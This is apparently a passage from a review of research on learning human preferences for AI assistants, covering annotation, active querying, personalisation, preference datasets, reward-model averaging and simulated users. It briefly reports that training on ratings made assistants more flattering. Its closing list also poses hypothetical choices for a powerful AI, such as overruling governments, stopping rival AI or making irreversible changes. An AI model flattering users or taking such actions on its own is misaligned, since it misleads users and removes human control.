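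The quality of the human work made a large difference. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two replies raised the average score by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points when annotators also had detailed guidelines, a search engine and other tools. This supports Xing's argument that people in a hurry miss the differences that matter. Having language models check the labels without human examples added only 0.1 points.

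The final 8-billion-parameter model also agreed with real users' choices 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the best earlier open models. So models can learn subjective preferences from more data, and the lack of progress in WorldPM may be due more to its use of forum votes than to the nature of people's tastes. But none of these scores measures whether a model understands what a user would want on reflection, because the tests count the user's actual choice as correct.

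### Choosing what to ask

Most of these experiments used comparisons that researchers had collected in advance. A learner can get more information from each comparison by choosing its questions. Suppose it is considering two equally likely reward functions. If both predict a 50% chance that a person will prefer reply A, her answer can't help the learner tell them apart. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, her answer provides about 0.53 bits of information about which is correct. The learner should therefore choose questions on which its candidate reward functions disagree, which aren't necessarily those on which people are evenly split.

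*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a language model with 9 billion parameters. The system trained several reward estimates together and measured uncertainty by how much they disagreed. For each request, it generated a set of replies and chose an informative pair to compare. It updated both the reward estimates and the language model after every 64 requests, so later comparisons used replies from the improved model. Adding a small positive constant to each training signal prevented the collapse in performance that had affected earlier systems of this kind.

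With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the system matched a standard method that used 200,000. The researchers expect the advantage to grow, so that a million well-chosen comparisons would be as useful as a billion ordinary ones, but this extrapolates far beyond the range they tested. The projection doesn't contradict the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found, because their theory assumes that nobody uses earlier answers to choose later questions.

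The comparisons in the experiment came from another reward model, which Google had trained on real human feedback. The same model also scored the final results, so the experiment measured how quickly a learner can adapt to one simulated judge. Real people get tired, disagree with each other and sometimes change their minds because of a question. Choosing questions well should still reduce the number of comparisons needed from them, but the reduction could be much smaller than tenfold.

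### Learning about one more person

An assistant also has to learn about people who contributed nothing to its training data. Starting from nothing with each of them would require far too many answers, but the assistant can use what it has learned from others. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents each person's preferences as a mixture of a few typical patterns, called prototypes. The system learns the prototypes, and a shared measure of how similar outputs are, from everyone's comparisons. For a new user, it keeps these fixed and learns only how much weight to give each prototype.

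In tests on summaries of Reddit posts, the system used ten comparisons from each new user to predict their other choices with 91.6% accuracy, close to the 92.8% it achieved for users in the training data. With 20 comparisons, it did about as well for new users as for those in the training data. An earlier method for personalising language models scored about 55% on new users, little better than chance.

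The test was easy, however. The dataset defined users' preferences by summary length, with one group always preferring longer summaries and the other shorter ones, so one error-free choice between a long and a short summary would have been enough to place someone in the right group. With 100 equally common groups, placing a person would take about 6.6 bits, or at least 42 comparisons at 0.16 bits each. That is still manageable, especially if an assistant can also learn from ordinary conversation.

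The method could help with the smoker if the training data included many smokers who want to stop and many who are content to smoke. Her answers to a few questions might then show which group she resembles, and the assistant could use what it had learned from other people to guess whether she would want an order held until morning. But the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the system can only place a person between its prototypes. If one prototype prefers summaries of 100 words and the other 300, a user who wants 500 will get something closer to 300, however many questions she answers. The assistant would have the same problem with someone whose wishes are unlike anyone's in the data, and it would need new training data from people more like her.

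## Whose desires the existing data record, and how well they predict people

Whether an assistant's training data include anyone like a new user depends on whom researchers asked and what they asked about. For HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic released in 2022 that is widely used to train reward models, crowd workers compared replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people describe their values, talk with 21 language models and rate the replies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons collected in five countries.

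In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) put dilemmas about driverless cars on a public website. Liu and colleagues trained the Skywork reward models on data from the SynPref-40M collection. A newer dataset, *PLURAL* (2026), contains invented comparisons made from answers to an international values survey.

| Dataset | Who judged | Coverage | Judgements | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
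| HH-RLHF | 115 people | English only | 169,352 comparisons | Requests for help and attempts to provoke harmful replies |
| PRISM | 1,500 people | 75 countries, nearly all in English | 68,371 ratings | Any topic, personal values, controversies |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India; 66% not in English | 233,319 comparisons | Set questions and people's own |
| Moral Machine | 2.3 million people | 233 countries and territories | 39.61 million decisions | Whom a driverless car should spare |
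| SynPref-40M | Mostly language models | More than 40 public sources | 40 million comparisons | Mixed, including code and factual questions |
| PLURAL | Language models, from survey answers | 20 countries | About 500,000 comparisons | Invented everyday scenarios |

### Many judgements from few people

In HH-RLHF, each person made about 1,470 comparisons on average, or nearly 1% of the set. The public version doesn't show who made which comparison, so its users can't check whether a few people with similar tastes made a large share of them. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely include detailed information about the people whose preferences they record.

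Research papers are often no clearer. Smart and colleagues' review, which found that most alignment papers don't define values, also found that only 29 of 94 papers reported how many annotators they used. Most of those pools had fewer than 100 people, and 91% of the papers named no particular group whose values an AI should follow. The count of 29 is approximate because the reviewers agreed on pool size only 64% of the time. One paper in the review, which describes a method for training GPT-3 to follow instructions, states that the method aligned the model with the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

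*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that many judgements come from very small pools of annotators, sometimes within the developer's own organisation. In one set it describes, 89.1% of the annotators identified as male and their median age was 26.

PRISM is much more varied, but everyone in it speaks English and works on the same crowdsourcing site. About 40% belong to the British and American samples, and the whole group is more White, Western and educated than the world's population. The Moral Machine reached far more people, but only those who chose to visit the website. The 130 countries that Awad and colleagues compared had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each.

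The Moral Machine also covers a very narrow set of questions, since its dilemmas vary only nine factors, such as the number of people at risk, their ages and whether they are crossing legally. Visitors strongly favoured sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of sparing a young character was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing an old one. These preferences varied in strength across three clusters of countries. Even where most people agree, their choices may not settle what a car should do. A German ethics commission ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age. Someone might save the child in a game and still want the law to follow that rule.

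Human annotators helped check only about 1 million of the 26 million SynPref-40M comparisons used in training, or roughly 4%, and models checked the rest. Models may also judge replies differently from people. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) cites research in which people were less sensitive to errors and favoured replies that shared their stance, while advanced models put more weight on correctness and harmlessness.

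PLURAL is designed to represent more countries without recruiting annotators in each one. Training on it reduced the gap between a model's answers and a country's survey profile by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. In blind tests, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting replies more representative of their national values. But the survey respondents never saw the scenarios. A respondent might have told a pollster that religion matters to her, but not which of two replies she would want after a bereavement, so a language model had to infer that preference.

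### Replies that nobody had the chance to choose

People can express preferences only among the replies they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If all the replies on offer are secular, a religious person's choice may show which tone she likes, but not that she wanted a mention of her faith.

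To see how often this happens, they surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person answered 20 questions by choosing among four replies, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. Some contrasted traditional values with secular ones, and others contrasted economic and physical security with self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same questions in English, almost all their replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people had preferences within the range that the models covered.

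Comparisons are usually collected by having models generate several replies independently. Only 15% of sets of four replies produced this way contained one with traditional values, and 30% contained one that emphasised security. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four replies representing diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Models tuned on the more varied sets moved towards a chosen value in about 70% to 90% of tests, while models tuned on ordinary sets barely changed. A language model chose the preferred replies in these experiments, so they show that variety makes different values learnable, but they don't measure how well any dataset represents real people.

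The questions in these datasets also leave some topics thinly covered. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that conversations in which users made claims were mostly about facts in HH-RLHF, while those in Community Alignment were more often about morals, relationships and how people see themselves. Because of gaps like these, Liu and colleagues could train on preference data for only 49 of their 66 values, even after searching six public datasets, including HH-RLHF and Community Alignment.

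### What a single score does to a disagreement

In HH-RLHF and PRISM, only one person judges the replies to each prompt, so nobody can see directly whether another person would have disagreed. Community Alignment has at least ten judges for each of 2,582 prompts. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements from 550 people, with ten judgements for every scenario. People could answer that neither action was better, and they did so 7% of the time.

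Most reward models, however, give each reply a single score, whoever is asking. Suppose many people compare two replies to the bereaved user. Reply A is secular and reply B mentions faith. For 60% of people, A is slightly better, by 1 point. For the other 40%, B is much better, by 10 points. If everyone picks the reply they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons. Training looks for the probability p of choosing A that makes the average penalty as small as possible:

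average penalty = −0.6 × ln p − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

The minimum is at p = 0.6, so under the Bradley–Terry formula the reward model scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But if a point means the same for everyone, people are better off with B on average, because A's average advantage over B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 points. The model would learn the same scores if the majority felt strongly and the minority hardly cared.

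Tuning can then exaggerate the majority's preference. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either reply. If the penalty for moving away from that model has a strength of 1, the tuned model gives reply A 60% of the time. If the strength is 0.1, it gives reply A 98% of the time, including to the people who strongly prefer B.

The ranking depends on how consistently people act on mild preferences. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, people with the mild preference choose A only 73% of the time, while those with the strong preference almost always choose B. A then wins only 44% of the comparisons, and B scores higher by about 0.25. With or without noise, the scores don't match what anyone thinks of the replies or show that there are two groups.

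PRISM uses a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" partly because ratings can record how strongly people feel. Kirk and colleagues warn that these ratings are harder to compare between people, because one person's 80 may mean the same as another's 60.

A different solution is to learn several value systems. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a society by a small number of these and assign each person to one. They measure how often the assigned system agrees with a person's choices, averaged over everyone. In the bereavement example, one system would score 60% and two would score 100%. They also check that the systems differ enough to be worth separating. They tested the method on choices between train journeys. An assistant could use such groups to give different replies to different people, but it would still need another way to make decisions that apply to everyone, such as whether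 a building should ban smoking on its balconies.

### Different wishes behind the same word

People can also seem to agree when they don't. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the short instructions that all 1,500 PRISM participants wrote for an imaginary AI. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by kindness and helpfulness at 23%, then usefulness and politeness at 22% each.

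Those who explained what they meant by truthfulness wanted different things. Some asked for all sides so they could decide for themselves. Some wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and others wanted unpopular facts without "political correctness". Suppose three smokers ask whether e-cigarettes are safer than cigarettes. One might want the view of a health agency, another the arguments on both sides, and the third the claims that agencies reject. A reward model that learns only that people like truthful answers can't predict which reply each smoker would accept as truthful.

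People disagreed about some traits. Of the 15% who mentioned how human an AI should seem, 57% wanted it to be more human-like and 33% objected. Of the 11% who mentioned restrictions on what an AI may say, 65% wanted them and 23% opposed them. Many people also made their wishes conditional, for example by asking an AI never to sound human unless the user requests it. A choice between two replies rarely captures such a condition.

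The percentages are based only on what participants thought to mention in about 40 words, so they understate what people care about. When Kirk and colleagues asked the same participants to rate the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, the average ratings were between 86 and 89 out of 100. Opinions were much more divided on whether an AI should reflect the user's own values, which had an average rating of 54. Sorting the written answers also took judgement, and two human coders agreed only moderately.

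Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that models' persistent factual errors show that current methods fail to identify what people want. The errors are weak evidence, because developers may know that users want accuracy and still be unable to provide it. Truthfulness also has different meanings, which is a better argument because someone would still have to choose between them even if models were more accurate.

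### Telling a reward model what one person values

Developers could avoid averaging by giving a reward model a description of the user. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 288 invented users, each combining one of 18 sets of values, based on real answers to the World Values Survey, with one of 16 sets of style preferences, such as whether replies should be long or short, warm or cold. Six models then picked which of two replies suited each user better.

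The best model was right 42% of the time without a profile and about 75% of the time with a full one, which contained around 200 statements about values and four about style. When the researchers supplied only the relevant statements, the best models were right more than 99% of the time. This figure is high partly because the researchers had kept only conversations that a strong model judged perfectly with the relevant information. The gap between the results with full profiles and with only the relevant statements still shows that the models had trouble working out which facts about a person mattered.

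When a reply matched the user's values but not their preferred style, the models tended to judge it by style. Without a user profile, they favoured secular values and long, confident answers. The six models included several small ones and all date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. But a real user's history can be much longer than 200 statements, and it may contain nothing about the question.

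### Predicting the answers of 1,052 people

Other researchers test how well a model can predict what a particular person will do. Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur, described in *Nature* in 2025, by tuning a language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, many of them simple tasks such as choosing between gambles. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from a description of the task and the participant's choices so far. It predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment.

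In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) studied people's attitudes as well as their choices. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories and views on social issues. The participants then completed surveys, economic games and experiments. The researchers gave a language model information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would. In the current version of the study, most of the simulations use Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

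| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, gender and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The same information, with a model tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

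Demographic facts predicted people's answers hardly better than guessing the most common answer. Adding the interview and survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the rate at which people repeated their own answers, which is strong evidence that detailed accounts of people's lives improve predictions.

Researchers often express such results as a share of people's own consistency. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), for example, cites a figure of 85% for earlier simulations based on interviews. This can make a simulation seem better at predicting individuals than it is. Using the figures in the table above, guessing the most common answer would score 59.3/79.5, or 75%, without any information about the individual.

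A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose someone gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. Two of her answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 90% of the time. Some of the differences between two interviews may also be real changes of mind.

The simulations did less well when money was at stake. In economic games, where participants decided how much to share with or entrust to others, adding the interview and survey answers did not improve the predictions. The average error was 0.29 with those answers and 0.27 with demographic facts alone, compared with 0.21 for people's own repeated choices. The simulated participants also acted more like earnings maximisers than the real ones did. What someone says about trust and fairness may not be enough to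 predict what she does with her own money.

### Averages that hide individuals

A low average error can also hide failures to predict unusual people. Suppose 80 people out of 100 score 3 on a five-point personality scale, ten score 1 and ten score 5. A model that gives everyone a 3 has an average error of only 0.4, but it is wrong by 2 points about every unusual person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when four language models read people's Facebook posts and answered a 60-question personality test as each person. The models did best on people near the middle of the range. For people at the extremes, they often predicted scores near the middle, or did well at one end and badly at the other. The models weren't consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and longer extracts didn't reliably help. The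 models were fairly old, and Facebook posts are less informative than a two-hour interview about someone's life.

Predictions about groups can be useful without identifying individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* predicted the direction of differences between groups with 84.3% accuracy, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. On held-out questions, it misplaced about 4.5% of answers, compared with 5.6% for giving every group the national result.

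Developers also use simulated people to test personalised assistants. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked this practice by inviting PRISM participants back after two years. In blind tests, 530 people talked with four versions of an assistant and ranked them. One version had learned from all the PRISM ratings together, and another had also learned each person's individual preferences. People chose the individual version's first reply as their favourite 31.8% of the time and the pooled version's 28.5% of the time, where chance would be 25%. Much of the benefit therefore came from varied feedback, and learning about each person added little.

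GPT-4o then played each participant, using their demographic details and written values. Across all the trials, its average rankings closely matched the human ones, though this comparison involved only four assistants. It was much worse at predicting individuals. It identified a participant's favourite assistant 40.1% of the time when it read their real conversations, and 32.3% of the time when it held its own. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. A developer who relied on these simulated users could correctly identify the most popular assistant and still give many people one that isn't their favourite.

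### What correct predictions leave open

A simulation of the smoker might correctly predict both that she will tell an interviewer she wants to stop and that she will smoke that evening. Predicting her words or her actions more accurately wouldn't show which of the two should guide the assistant.

The PRISM-X results contain a similar conflict. Training on people's ratings made the assistants more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, and people rated replies with these traits more highly. Yet in the original survey, 18% of participants objected to an AI that tries to influence people or is biased. The ratings came from short conversations, so they don't show whether people would want months of flattery.

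There is some evidence that people have lasting wishes to model. When Kirk and colleagues showed the returning participants what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% said it still reflected their preferences. But it is easy to agree with one's own general statement, and in the original study such stated preferences were only weakly related to how people judged replies in conversation.

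None of these datasets records considered judgements about the choices that only a very powerful AI would face, such as:

- whether to change what a whole population wants, if people would approve afterwards;
- whether to create large numbers of new minds, and what those minds should want;
- how to divide resources between people alive now and those who might live millions of years later;
- when to overrule a government, or stop someone from building a rival AI;
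- whether to make a change that nobody could reverse, when its effects are too complex for any person to inspect.

The Moral Machine comes closest because its questions are about who should live, but each question offers two clear outcomes of a single accident. Researchers could write questions about the larger choices, and a good model might predict the answers. But people would be judging a short description of something they had never experienced, and Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment showed how much the wording can matter. Researchers can ask a smoker again after she has stopped, but they could not check most of these answers against what people decide after living with the results.
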